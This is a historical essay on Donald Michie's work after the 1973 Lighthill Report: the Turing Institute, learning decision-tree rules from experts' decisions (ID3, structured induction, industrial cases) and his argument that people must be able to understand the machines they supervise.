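# Donald Michie after the Lighthill Report: the Turing Institute, rule learning and the demand for understandable machines

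## From the Lighthill Report to the Turing Institute

Donald Michie (1923–2007) founded artificial intelligence (AI) research at the University of Edinburgh. As a teenager he broke codes at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime cipher centre, where he befriended Alan Turing. He then made a career in genetics, and in 1963 started a small computing group in an Edinburgh flat. The British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* says he "almost single-handedly established AI research in Britain". By 1973 the group had become a school of four departments, with a robot called Freddy that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. The applied mathematician James Lighthill then told the main funder of British university science that the core of this work had little future, and Michie lost the robot and his department.

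### Lighthill's three categories

The mathematician was Sir James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics. Lighthill (1972) explained in his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Science Research Council (SRC) needed a general view of the field because it was receiving more and more applications for AI funding from several disciplines. He claimed no expertise in AI and undertook only to describe how it looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion with researchers.

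Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. A stood for advanced automation, meaning machines for particular practical jobs such as reading print or assembling parts in a factory. C stood for computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which psychologists and biologists used models to try to understand the brain. B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and covered the general-purpose work that was supposed to join A and C into one science. Lighthill thought A and C were healthy and expected each to do best close to its parent discipline. He expected B to wither, along with the idea of AI as a single field.

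Much of Lighthill's case rested on the combinatorial explosion. A program that weighs ten options at each step faces a hundred sequences after two steps and a million after six, so a general method that solves a toy problem may fail on a real one. Lighthill accepted that human knowledge of a narrow subject could reduce the search. According to *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), a retrospect by the former civil servant Martin Lam, he was impressed by DENDRAL, which infers the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, but credited its success to the human estimates built into it. He was also impressed by Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a world of toy blocks, but classed it under C. Because these successes were credited elsewhere, B was unlikely to be judged favourably. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), the American AI pioneer John McCarthy called the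 division into categories eccentric.

Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, recalled that Lighthill asked to see Freddy on a visit to Edinburgh in 1972 but did not want to see the robot run or hear the project's leaders explain it. Michie was an injured party, but his account fits McCarthy's complaint, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but cited none of their papers.

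The SRC published the survey in 1973 with replies from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Sutherland thought B ought to stand for "basic". Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for better computers. Longuet-Higgins, who led another of the Edinburgh groups, sided with Lighthill. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, traces the term "cognitive science" to the reply by Longuet-Higgins, who wanted a name for the use of computers to understand the mind. He thought this was the only good reason for doing AI.

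### A small unit and a small world

Edinburgh then held its own inquiry, which Jim Howe, who ran one of the school's departments, describes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007). In 1974 a committee under Professor Norman Feather advised the university to keep AI but scrap the school. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence took over most of the work, first under Bernard Meltzer and from 1977 under Howe. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Michie directed a separate body, the Machine Intelligence Research Unit, until 1984.

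With Freddy gone, the unit turned to chess endings, the last phase of a game, when only a few pieces remain. They suited a small group because the work needed only a computer. Masters had studied them for centuries, so a program could be compared with human expertise. In the simpler endings, a computer can also find the correct answer for every position, which is possible in few other fields of human skill. A king and rook against a lone king, for example, can be arranged on the board in about a quarter of a million ways. A program lists them all, marks those that are checkmate, then marks those from which one move forces checkmate, and works backwards until it has settled every position. The result is an endgame database, a table that gives the value or the best move for each position.

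Two further ideas, expert systems and rule induction, gave the chess work its purpose. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialist field from stored rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and can explain its advice by showing which rules it used. One of the best known, XCON, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure its computers, and by Lam's account it and its companion program grew to between 20,000 and 30,000 rules. Rule induction gives part of the job of finding such rules to a program, which receives a set of cases already decided (these positions are won, those are drawn) and works out general rules that reproduce the decisions. An endgame database supplies plenty of decided cases and lets researchers check the finished rules against every possible position in that endgame.

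Michie promoted expert systems well beyond chess. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* on the website of Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI), he edited a book on them in 1979 and founded the British Computer Society's specialist group on them in 1980. By then companies were interested, and he had somewhere to work that did not depend on the research council.

### The Turing Institute, 1983–94

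Published dates for the founding of the Turing Institute run from 1982 to 1986. The best-supported sequence starts in June 1983, when Michie, Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett formed it out of the Edinburgh unit. Williams (2024), in a history of AI at Edinburgh, also gives 1983. Sir Graham Hills of Strathclyde University helped to bring the institute to Glasgow, with support from the Scottish Development Agency, the public body for Scottish industry. Michie directed the Edinburgh unit until 1984, when he became an emeritus professor. The AIAI curriculum vitae lists the institute under that year. He became the institute's Chief Scientist in 1986, which may explain the latest founding date. The Machine Intelligence Research Unit had existed at Edinburgh since 1974, so The Herald's account, in which Michie created it in Glasgow and later renamed it, cannot be right. The Alan Turing Institute in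 London is a different body, which five universities and a research council created in 2015, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute* page.

The Turing Institute in Glasgow was a company that did basic and applied research. Firms in Europe, the United States and Japan bought its software, training and consultancy. Subscribers to its library dialled in and received weekly summaries of new AI papers. The US Office of Naval Research, Sun Microsystems and the European Community's ESPRIT programme paid for projects. The American company Westinghouse, pleased with a rule-learning project at one of its nuclear plants, funded a new robot, Freddy 3.

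The institute also received government money through the Alvey Programme. Britain launched this scheme for joint research between companies and universities in advanced computing in 1983, after Japan's Fifth Generation project had alarmed Western governments. In 1984 the institute became an Alvey "journeyman" centre, where IBM, British Airways, Shell, Unilever and others sent staff to develop AI applications for their employers.

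The institute ran a broad programme for a company that had to earn its income. Besides rule learning, it had a postgraduate school, a computer-vision group and a human–computer interface group, whose leader, Jim Alty, became chief executive. It staged the first Robot Olympics in 1990, a year after its financial difficulties began. One large client, the interbank messaging society SWIFT, had commissioned an online manual that went live in 1988. That relationship ended partly because a key member of the SWIFT team died in the Lockerbie bombing that December. The timing suggests, but does not establish, a connection with the institute's financial difficulties.

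The best evidence on how the institute ended is a pair of parliamentary answers printed in Hansard (1994) on 14 June. When the institute became a limited company in 1992, Scottish Enterprise, the development agency's successor, took £100,000 of ordinary shares and £150,000 of preference shares, and its representative on the board acted as non-executive chairman. The minister, Mr Stewart, understood that the agency had known of the difficulties for about six months before the liquidation and had played no part in the directors' decision to call in the liquidator. He added that the company had made no official approach for further help "since it had been made clear" that everything possible had been done for it in its present form. Whether "since" means "because" or "after", the agency had already ruled out further help. Six months is oddly short, given that the institute had been in trouble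 in 1989. Either that trouble was much milder than the final crisis, or the agency learned of the difficulties late even though its representative was chairman.

The Edinburgh Gazette (1994) published the liquidator's notice that members and creditors had appointed him on 11 July. Neither the liquidator nor the minister said why the institute failed or how much it owed. The scientists and the development agency blamed each other.

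The Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI) at Edinburgh offers a close comparison with the Turing Institute. Howe launched it in July 1983, a month after the Turing Institute's founding, as a non-profit body with the university's agreement. Austin Tate took over as director after a year. Howe reports that a ten-year review found that AIAI had about twenty technical staff and a turnover of just under £1 million, and that it had broken even from the outset. These are the founder's figures, but the institute did last, and AIAI's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute* page places it within Edinburgh's School of Informatics since 2011.

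Both institutes sold AI to industry in the same country from the same year, so the market alone does not explain why one failed. AIAI had the narrower job of teaching clients to build their own systems in three related areas, while the university department next door did the basic research with separate funding. The Turing Institute tried to fund robotics, vision research and a graduate school from contract income. That is the most likely reason for their different outcomes, though it remains an inference without the accounts. Michie had met this problem before, with a company he and Howe set up in 1969 to sell the Edinburgh programming language POP-2. Howe says its development costs were too high for the demand.

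### The quarrel over policy

In 1990, when the institute was already in difficulty, *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published Lam's retrospective on the Lighthill report, with comments from AI researchers. Lam thought Lighthill was more right than wrong. Michie titled his comment "end of a shotgun divorce". The divorce was between the engineering of intelligent machines and the study of the mind.

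Michie first objected to the procedure. In June 1972 the SRC's Computing Science Committee had produced a policy review that named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics for more support, and the council endorsed and published it. According to Michie, the SRC's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, read this review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. The council never formally considered Lighthill's survey, so its official policy was still expansion even as funding fell.

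Michie's account is well supported. McCarthy also names Flowers as the man who asked for the survey, and Lighthill offered it as help for lay council members who were preparing to study specialist reports. The survey ended up replacing the expert advice it was meant to precede.

Lighthill's independence is open to question. The historian Jon Agar used archival records to reinterpret the episode in the *British Journal for the History of Science*, and Bushell draws on his finding that Lighthill received fairly strong guidance about what the survey should conclude. Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for expensive American computers, and the SRC seems to have worried about the cost. Agar also points to Lighthill's own views, arguing that he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. If so, the SRC had picked a man already inclined to the answer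 it wanted.

Howe gives a less flattering reason for the inquiry, saying that the SRC brought in Lighthill in reaction to discord among the founders of the Edinburgh department. They had disagreed from the start about what AI was for. Michie wanted principles for building intelligent robots, while Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory wanted theories of the mind. The quarrels continued after Gregory left in 1970, and the SRC heard about them.

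Michie doesn't mention this discord in his article. He remembers the school as a "research power-house" and praises Longuet-Higgins's unit without saying which side its leader took. Howe had an interest of his own, since he had led the department that survived. But Bushell, who looks after Longuet-Higgins's papers, describes the same friction over administrative duties and access to computers. The discord helps explain why Flowers might have distrusted Edinburgh's account of itself, but it is a poor reason for a verdict on the whole field.

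Michie also objected to the choice of an outsider. He pointed out that when the United States cut its support for machine translation in 1966, it acted on the advice of a committee whose chairman was research director of Bell Laboratories and knew the subject. Whether or not the decision was right, the researchers could believe that someone competent had examined their work.

Lam replied at the end of the exchange, in a contribution shared with Sparck Jones in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*. He wrote that insiders argue their own case, and that he had seen research programmes evaluated by people who had taken the programmes' money. He concluded that somebody without a stake has to judge. Michie had already half conceded this. His article closes with a British defence committee of 1912 that sifted documents, cross-examined expert witnesses and then recommended giving up aeroplanes for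 balloons, only for its chairman to reverse himself the next year. If careful procedure can produce such bad advice, the flaws in Lighthill's commission do not show that Lighthill was wrong.

Michie and Lam also disagreed about the damage the Lighthill report had done. Lam's article had argued that AI was a worldwide effort, so a British report could not have caused its disappointments. Michie answered that this might conceivably be true of America or Japan, but not of Britain, where the collapse of funding had driven trained people abroad. He said the most gifted left first because they could most easily find posts. He gave no numbers and relied on a 1982 study by the historian James Fleck. In his rejoinder, Lam said instead that it was impossible to test whether AI would have thrived without the report. If so, his article should not have ruled out that possibility.

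Lam also gave the best evidence against his own view. He had sat on a government board that allocated research money and, in the same period, on a jury. He noticed that both groups waited in silence until someone expressed a strong opinion, then supported it. He thought the survey had influenced committees in the same way, especially the many members who had never read it. Howe describes a loss of confidence that lasted ten years, and his department had four academic staff when the Alvey money arrived.

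Still, Michie's phrase "wholesale shut-down" is an exaggeration. While funding was scarce, David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, and Alan Bundy worked on programs that plan their own solutions to mathematical problems.

Lam found that continuous speech recognition and general machine vision were still out of practical reach in 1990, as Lighthill had foreseen, but that machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected. He also quoted American press reports of an "AI winter" in the United States, where there had been no equivalent of the Lighthill report. Forecasts there of annual sales by 1990 had shrunk from $4 billion to some hundreds of millions. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought both sides were ignoring the size of the workforce. Her university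 had about twenty-five graduate students in biology for every one in AI, and given that ratio she was surprised that AI had got as far as it had.

Michie's real dispute with Lighthill was over a narrower point, Lighthill's aim of damping down enthusiasm for "cooperation between biologists and computer scientists", as he described it in a 1986 interview that Michie quotes. Michie thought this was nonsense because computation and cognition overlap, and AI is the name for the overlap. His example was Freddy, to which Gregory and other psychologists had contributed ideas and years of work. Lam's article gives a better example. Lighthill had expected models of nerve networks to benefit psychology more than computing, but Lam reported that by 1990 computer scientists were turning simplified networks of that kind into products that learned to recognise patterns. This work brought ideas from Lighthill's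 category C into category A, across the bridge between them that he had thought worthless.

Michie's last charge was that Alvey inherited Lighthill's prejudice. He wrote that its officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and coined "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. The label did exist, and Lam himself observed that it matched Lighthill's category A. But Alvey still funded AI. Its official reviewer estimated that academic AI had gained 150 or 200 professional staff, and Howe's department grew from 4 academics to 15. One of the department's four areas of growth was robotics, which Lighthill had put under category B. That hardly fits Michie's claim that the middle of the field was "frozen".

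Michie has a stronger case on machine learning, which Howe does not list. Howe's other three areas are knowledge-based systems, mathematical reasoning and natural language. Michie argued that planning or logic programming could pass as ordinary computing, whereas nobody could justify research on learning without appealing to the forbidden link with the mind. He said that private initiative had to rescue it, independently of government funding. That was true of several firms that sold rule induction, but less true of the Turing Institute, which had a development agency behind it and trained industry's staff under Alvey.

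## Learning rules from experts' decisions instead of their words

Most early builders of expert systems relied on dialogue acquisition, in which a programmer questioned a specialist, wrote down the rules the specialist stated, and tested them on cases. Michie thought this would fail for the skills customers most wanted, and proposed inducing the rules from the specialist's decisions instead. The firms that sold rule induction were offering a substitute for the interview.

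### The case for asking

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group behind DENDRAL, made the best-known case for interviewing experts. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only slightly from its method of reasoning. Much of this knowledge is not in textbooks, so someone has to get it from the experts. He called that person a knowledge engineer, a term he had shortened from Michie's 1968 phrase "epistemological engineering".

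His newest example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a San Francisco medical centre. Engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist and drew out 55 rules. On 150 further cases PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined agreement. The job took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than ten person-weeks of the engineers'.

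Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that the engineer has to uncover the rest by patiently analysing many specific problems. Stanford's interviews already relied heavily on cases, so Michie's contrast between what experts say and what they do was sharper than the difference in practice.

In the same paper, Feigenbaum admitted that acquiring specialist knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building such programs, an admission Michie seized on. Feigenbaum was the leading advocate of interviewing experts, but he was already trying induction. He made the admission while introducing META-DENDRAL, which used measurements from known molecules to infer rules for how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. It recreated rules that the team had earlier obtained from chemists, and found good new ones for a family of molecules whose theory chemists had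 not fully worked out.

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, also claimed that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it that experts can state. He said that extensive tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had settled the matter, but gave no figures for them. If the share were the same for every skill, interviewing experts would be slow but would eventually succeed.

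In his 1990 comment on Lam's article, Michie illustrated the point with an example from the psychologist Michael Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds with hardly a mistake, but needs several minutes to fill in the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard and is likely to make errors. Typists often report that they can locate some letters only by starting to type them and noticing where the finger goes. Anyone who wants to know the layout should therefore record the keystrokes. Michie's rule of thumb was that experts who recognise a situation and act on it in under a second can explain nothing, while those who take more than a minute can probably explain some of their strategy.

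This supports a claim about speed better than one about complexity. Typing is fast and automatic, but the layout of the letters is simple. Interpreting a lung test is presumably slower, and by Michie's own rule of thumb a physician might be able to explain much of it, as PUFF suggests. His argument is most convincing for skills that are both fast and complicated.

### How ID3 builds a rule

Michie's alternative needed a program that could learn efficiently from examples. He found one in 1978, while teaching a graduate course at Stanford. He set the class a problem from the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the side with the knight, whatever move it made, would lose either the knight or the game on the next move. A master sees this in seconds, but Michie's group thought it too complex to program by ordinary means.

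Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the exercise. As a doctoral student he had assisted the psychologist Earl Hunt, whose Concept Learning System built decision trees from examples. By the end of term Quinlan had a program that solved Michie's problem. His extension of Hunt's method became ID3.

ID3 starts with a set of cases, each described by the same list of attributes and each with a decision attached. It finds the attribute that best separates the decisions, splits the cases accordingly, and repeats the process on each group until all the cases in a group have the same decision. Take eight invented decisions by the operator of a machine room:

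| Temperature | Vibration | Decision | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Shut down | 1 |
| High | Low | Shut down | 2 |
| Normal | High | Shut down | 1 |
| Normal | Low | Continue | 4 |

ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of the cases has decision i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every case has the same decision. With two possible decisions, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the cases are split evenly between them. The operator chose to shut down four times and to continue four times, so the starting entropy is 1 bit.

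Suppose the tree tests temperature first. The three high-temperature cases all ended in a shutdown, so their entropy is 0. Of the five normal-temperature cases, one was a shutdown and four were not, so their entropy is about 0.72. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is (3/8 × 0) + (5/8 × 0.72), or about 0.45 bits. Testing temperature therefore removes about 0.55 bits of the original uncertainty, which is its information gain.

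For vibration, the two high cases were both shutdowns and have an entropy of 0. The six low cases contain two shutdowns and four continuations, with an entropy of about 0.92. The weighted remainder is 6/8 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits, so vibration gains only about 0.31. ID3 therefore asks about temperature first. Only the normal-temperature group is still mixed, and vibration separates it completely. The finished rule is:

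*If the temperature is high, shut down. Otherwise, if the vibration is high, shut down. Otherwise, continue.*

Given a large collection of cases, ID3 builds its first tree from a small sample and tests it on the rest. It then adds a batch of the cases it misclassified to the sample, discards the old tree and builds a new one. Michie said a very hard problem might need about twenty rounds.

The operator never had to state the rule, but somebody had to decide to record temperature and vibration. If the operator had been listening for a grinding noise that nobody recorded, ID3 could not have discovered it. Michie conceded that he knew of no source for the list of attributes except the specialist. He thought specialists could easily provide one, and that unnecessary attributes did no harm because ID3 leaves them out of the tree.

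The list of attributes is sometimes much harder to get right than Michie suggested. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) describes a project to classify faint objects in a survey of the sky. The first decision trees did badly on new objects. Accuracy reached 94%, which was good enough for the astronomers, only after they had helped the programmers devise more attributes. Engineers still had to interview experts, but induction made the interview easier because "what do you look at?" is a simpler question than "what is your rule?"

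### Trees that nobody could read

Quinlan next tried a harder version of the knight problem, in which the side with the rook moves first and must find the winning move. He worked out 49 attributes and gave ID3 715 positions. It produced a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. His best hand-written program had taken him months and ran five times slower. But the tree meant nothing to a chess master, and Michie said his group had repeatedly found the same with other chess material.

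The trouble is that ID3 picks whichever attribute best sorts the remaining cases at each point, and nothing in the calculation keeps questions about the same chess idea together. Parts of one threat can end up in distant branches, mixed with parts of others. This hardly matters in a tree of two questions, but in a tree of 177 nodes the reader has to remember a series of answers along each path without knowing what they mean together.

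Michie's doctoral student Alen Shapiro found a remedy in structured induction, which he developed and tested in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). The expert first divides the problem into sub-problems that are meaningful in the field. ID3 then learns a small tree for each sub-problem from its own attributes and examples. Each small tree's answer becomes a single attribute in the tree above it. A player reading the top-level rule sees a familiar idea, such as a double attack, and can look one level down to see how the program recognises it.

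Shapiro's harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the white pawn one step from becoming a queen. The program had to determine whether White could win. Shapiro split the problem into nine named sub-problems on four levels, including one each for double attacks, checkmate threats and delayed skewers, in which the rook eventually attacks the king along a line and wins what stands behind it. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. The finished rule was 100% correct on a task that players of international master standard find difficult.

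Shapiro also produced 50 trees for this ending without the structure, and they were 100% correct too. The structure made the rules readable, but an expert had to identify the main parts of the problem, so the method still relied partly on what experts could put into words. Michie had no objection in principle to using what experts could say, as long as most of the knowledge came from examples. Structured induction works when experts can outline a skill, even if they can't supply the detail.

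Industry took up the method. According to Langley and Simon, British Petroleum used it to design vessels that separate natural gas from crude oil. The developers obtained some 2,500 rules, in 25 sets, from 1,600 examples. By 1987 the resulting software took ten minutes to do a job that had taken experts more than a day.

### Soybeans

The best-known comparison of interviewing and induction concerned soybean diseases. Ryszard Michalski and his colleagues in Illinois built two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 diseases from 35 descriptors of the plant and its surroundings. They based one set on interviews with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, and induced the other from 307 diagnosed cases. They then tested both on 376 new cases.

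By Michie's account, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time, while the induced rules were right more than 99% of the time and misdiagnosed only one plant. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93% with the computer's help, then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material. The learning program was Michalski's, not ID3, and in the same talk Michie left open whether Michalski's methods could ever become cost-effective tools.

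Michie took the figures of 83%, 93% and 99% from *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976). Others usually cite a 1980 paper by Michalski and Chilausky, which Michie also lists. Shapiro describes the 1980 study as a further, more detailed comparison with new material and several sources of expert knowledge, in which the induced rules again did better.

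The second study has been difficult to check. In 1991 Marion Edwards tried to reproduce some of its results by hand from the public copy of the soybean data, and failed. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports that she found contradictions in the public data, including 144 plants recorded as having fallen over despite normal stems, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no. Her own test of the expert's rules gave an average of 83%. This matches Michie's number but does not confirm it, because she used different data and counted a diagnosis as correct even if the rules also named several other diseases for the same plant.

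Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence for Michie's claim that interviewing fails as skills become more complex. Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, accepted that induced rules had beaten an expert's, but only "for some simple types of task". Matching a fixed list of symptoms to a disease is much simpler than the skills Michie had in mind. Jacobsen also closed more than half the gap after seeing where his rules went wrong.

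### The uranium plant and other customers

Michie's favourite industrial example came from Westinghouse. According to the curriculum vitae on AIAI's website, a rule-based program of 1984 raised the yield of a uranium-refining plant from less than 85% to about 95% and saved more than $10 million a year. The plant made nuclear fuel, turning uranium hexafluoride gas into pellets of uranium dioxide, though some accounts call it a nuclear power plant.

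Langley and Simon confirm much of the story. Westinghouse's experts could not predict which batches of pellets would be good, and statistical methods had helped only in part, because the causes interacted. William Leech of Westinghouse collected records of good and bad batches with the settings used for each. From these he induced rules for the quality of the pellets, then for the qualities of the powder that went into them. Experienced engineers approved the rules, technicians began to use them, and output and yield rose. Langley and Simon also give a figure of more than $10 million a year, but they describe it as additional business, which differs from savings because extra sales bring extra costs.

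Westinghouse's own documents support this account. *Early Data Mining Application*, a lecture slide, quotes Leech in 1985 as reporting higher throughput, better yield and less inventory. The company's patent application, *Method and apparatus for automated rule based process control with feedback* (Leech and Dean, 1987), cites Quinlan's work for the calculation of information gain and adds weights so that the tree can favour the settings that are cheapest to change. Westinghouse clearly used the method and valued it, but Michie is the only source for the rise from 85% to 95%.

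According to Leech, there was "no human expert who understood the integrated process behavior", so the program learned from what happened in the plant rather than from experts' decisions. This is a good argument for induction, because nobody could have stated the rules in an interview, but it is not evidence that experts use unspoken rules.

The same is true of a credit-scoring project that Michie and his colleagues carried out for American Express in Britain. Loan officers were right no more than half the time about which borderline applicants would default. A decision tree of about 20 nodes, learned from 1,014 past cases, correctly classified 70% of these applicants. It took less than a week to develop, and the company liked being able to give applicants reasons for its decisions.

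Two other factories provide a more direct test. At Enichem, an Italian chemical company, researchers interviewed an expert and built a system by hand to diagnose faults in motor pumps. They later induced new rules from 209 examples labelled by the same expert. The new rules were more accurate and replaced the old ones. When the expert retired, they helped a less experienced successor. At a steelworks in Jesenice, Slovenia, developers had interviewed a chemist about the emulsion that cools and lubricates the rolling mill, but the interviews failed. They then learned a decision tree from his decisions, which worked until the factory changed its emulsion. New examples alone did not repair the tree, so the developers had to consult the chemist again and choose new attributes.

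Even so, much of the evidence for commercial success came from people with something to sell. Langley and Simon say few results appeared in the scientific literature, and they relied on private communications from software companies for many of their examples. In his 1990 article, Michie wrote of clients gaining millions of dollars a year, but mostly didn't name them. He did name Siemens, for which a firm called Brainware had installed a system of more than 30,000 rules, and said nobody could feasibly have built that system by dialogue acquisition. But by Lam's count, XCON and its companion were nearly as large, and engineers had written their rules by hand.

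### Expert-Ease, RuleMaster and the autopilots

Michie was one of those selling rule-learning software. His Edinburgh laboratory extended ID3 to handle numbers as well as yes-or-no attributes, and a commercial version called Expert-Ease ran on the IBM Personal Computer. Users applied it to tasks as different as classifying lymphatic cancers and forecasting the Dow Jones index.

RuleMaster, which Stephen Muggleton designed at Edinburgh, added the hierarchy of sub-problems that Expert-Ease lacked. An American insurer of industrial equipment used it to build a system that diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers from gases dissolved in their oil. Michie reported that the system agreed with its expert in all 30 test cases. Langley and Simon report a much larger test, in which it disagreed with the expert in only 4 of 859 cases. Both figures measure agreement with the expert rather than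 the accuracy of the expert's diagnoses.

Another RuleMaster system forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States, using rules learned from about 140 examples. Michie said it compared favourably with the national forecasting centre "over a number of test cases". Langley and Simon report that the trial lasted one week and included five severe storms.

The autopilots that Michie developed with Claude Sammut are the closest parallel to the typist, because pilots make many small corrections too quickly to explain them. Sammut, Michie and two colleagues recorded people flying a simulated aircraft, and used the instrument readings and the pilot's action at each time step as a training case. They divided the flight into tasks such as taking off, turning and landing, and had a decision-tree program learn rules for each. The rules flew the simulated plane as accurately as the pilot they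 imitated, and later work suggested that training with added turbulence made such rules more robust.

The program learned a fast skill from behaviour alone, as Michie had said it could. But people still divided the skill into tasks, and a simulator tolerates errors much better than an aeroplane does.

### Rival methods

Rule learning was one of several ways a program could learn from examples. Statisticians had long sorted cases into classes, and by the late 1980s neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, were doing the same. These approaches sometimes overlapped. Langley and Simon point out that statisticians had independently developed decision trees. American Express used the older statistical method for the clear cases and Michie's tree for the borderline ones.

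Michie helped organise a test of the competing methods. In 1994 he co-edited *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, which compared programs from all three traditions on the same data sets. Different methods did best on different problems, so customers had no general reason to choose decision trees on accuracy alone.

The remaining argument for rules was that people can read them. R. R. Donnelley, an American printing company, benefited from this when grooves formed on its printing cylinders and spoiled the pages. Researchers induced a decision tree from records of good and bad runs, and posted a short list of rules from it on the plant floor. Stoppages fell from 384 in 1990 to 135 in 1991 and 66 in 1992, as the printing teams came to trust the rules. But Langley and Simon warn that experts do not always find logical rules easier to understand than other forms of learned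 knowledge, as Quinlan's 177-node tree had already shown.

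## Why Michie thought incomprehensible machines were dangerous

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed a chess program at a computing congress in Toronto. It played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook, and looked up every move in a database of about four million positions. The side with the queen can win from nearly all of them, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against Thompson's program many times and never won.

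Berliner and Day then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and the program contained only positions and moves. In Michie's account, which van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the program had "no conceptual interface". He meant that nothing in it corresponded to the way players think about an ending, such as "White must drive the king to the edge now".

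The program played perfectly, and two masters discovered that they understood the ending less well than they had believed. Their lack of understanding did no harm in chess, but Michie feared that people would also fail to understand the programs that would run steelworks or direct aircraft.

### The human window

A program could also play this ending without a table, using only the rules of chess and an instruction to try every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game. A person can easily check such a program but can't carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies. Nobody could memorise the table. Someone could print it like a telephone directory and look up each move, but the entry would give no hint of what the move was for.

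Programs that a person can both understand and carry out lie between these extremes, in a range Michie called the human window. Programmers can reach it from either end. They can start from the table, group the positions that call for the same move and describe each group by a few features, as rule induction does with an endgame database. Or they can start from the search and ask a chess expert to split the ending into stages, each with its own goal, so that the program searches only as far as the next goal. Michie had designed a programming language for this second kind of program by 1976.

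Splitting the search into stages takes much less work. If each side always has ten possible moves and the win takes twelve moves, counting both sides, a full search would examine 10¹² sequences. If an expert can divide the win into three stages of four moves, the program examines 10⁴ sequences for each stage, or 30,000 in all.

Chess was one case of a wider problem. In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, Michie (1982) described a class of computing tasks, including transport scheduling and stock control, for which no program is both small enough and fast enough to be practical. He thought programmers had left such tasks alone for about twenty years partly because a human expert could usually find an acceptable answer. On that view, skilled people already work inside the window.

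Van Emden and Vellino compared the storage needed to play chess from a table with that needed to play by search. A table for king and pawn against king has only 98,304 entries. For the whole game, they used an estimate of 10⁵⁰ positions and allowed ten bytes for each, which comes to 10⁴² gigabytes (they print 10³⁹, apparently a slip). A program that searched the whole game would need only about 10,000 bytes of code, but no computer could finish running it.

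Van Emden and Vellino also offer an economic argument for the middle. The cheapest workable system usually combines some extra memory with some extra processing power, and a program that suits such a machine is likely to use stages or classes of position. Concepts would then save money as well as help people. But they concede that even the cheapest computers on sale can now hold the complete table for a small ending like Thompson's. As memory gets cheaper, the economic reason for making such programs understandable disappears, leaving only Michie's reason.

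A program's size and speed are also a weaker guide to whether it falls within the window than Michie's phrase suggests. Quinlan's 177-node tree for the knight ending was tiny beside Thompson's table, and anyone could have followed its questions one at a time, yet a chess master could make no sense of it. To be understood, a program has to use ideas that its reader already has or can learn, and counts of bytes or processor cycles don't measure that.

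### Steel, aircraft and nuclear alarms

Michie's main industrial example was a Hoogovens steel mill in the Netherlands, which Hedley Voysey had described in *New Scientist* in 1977. The mill passed hot slabs through a series of rollers, each running faster than the one before, and a mistake in the speeds could stop the whole line, at great expense. Hoogovens replaced its operators with a computer because engineers had accurate mathematical models of the process. The results still disappointed the company, so it brought the operators back as supervisors who could override the computer.

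This arrangement failed too. The operators could not make sense of what the line was doing under computer control, and were tempted to step in even when the computer was running it more accurately than they could. After they learned not to step in, they also failed to do so when it was necessary. Michie concluded that people cannot supervise a program if its designers considered only its performance. He expected the same trouble in air traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power stations.

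The Hoogovens case is persuasive evidence that the operators needed to tell normal running from a fault, but better instruments might have let them do this without any explanation of the computer's reasoning. Hoogovens could also have improved the controller until it needed no supervisor. Michie's conclusion follows only where designers can do neither and somebody still has to be ready to take over.

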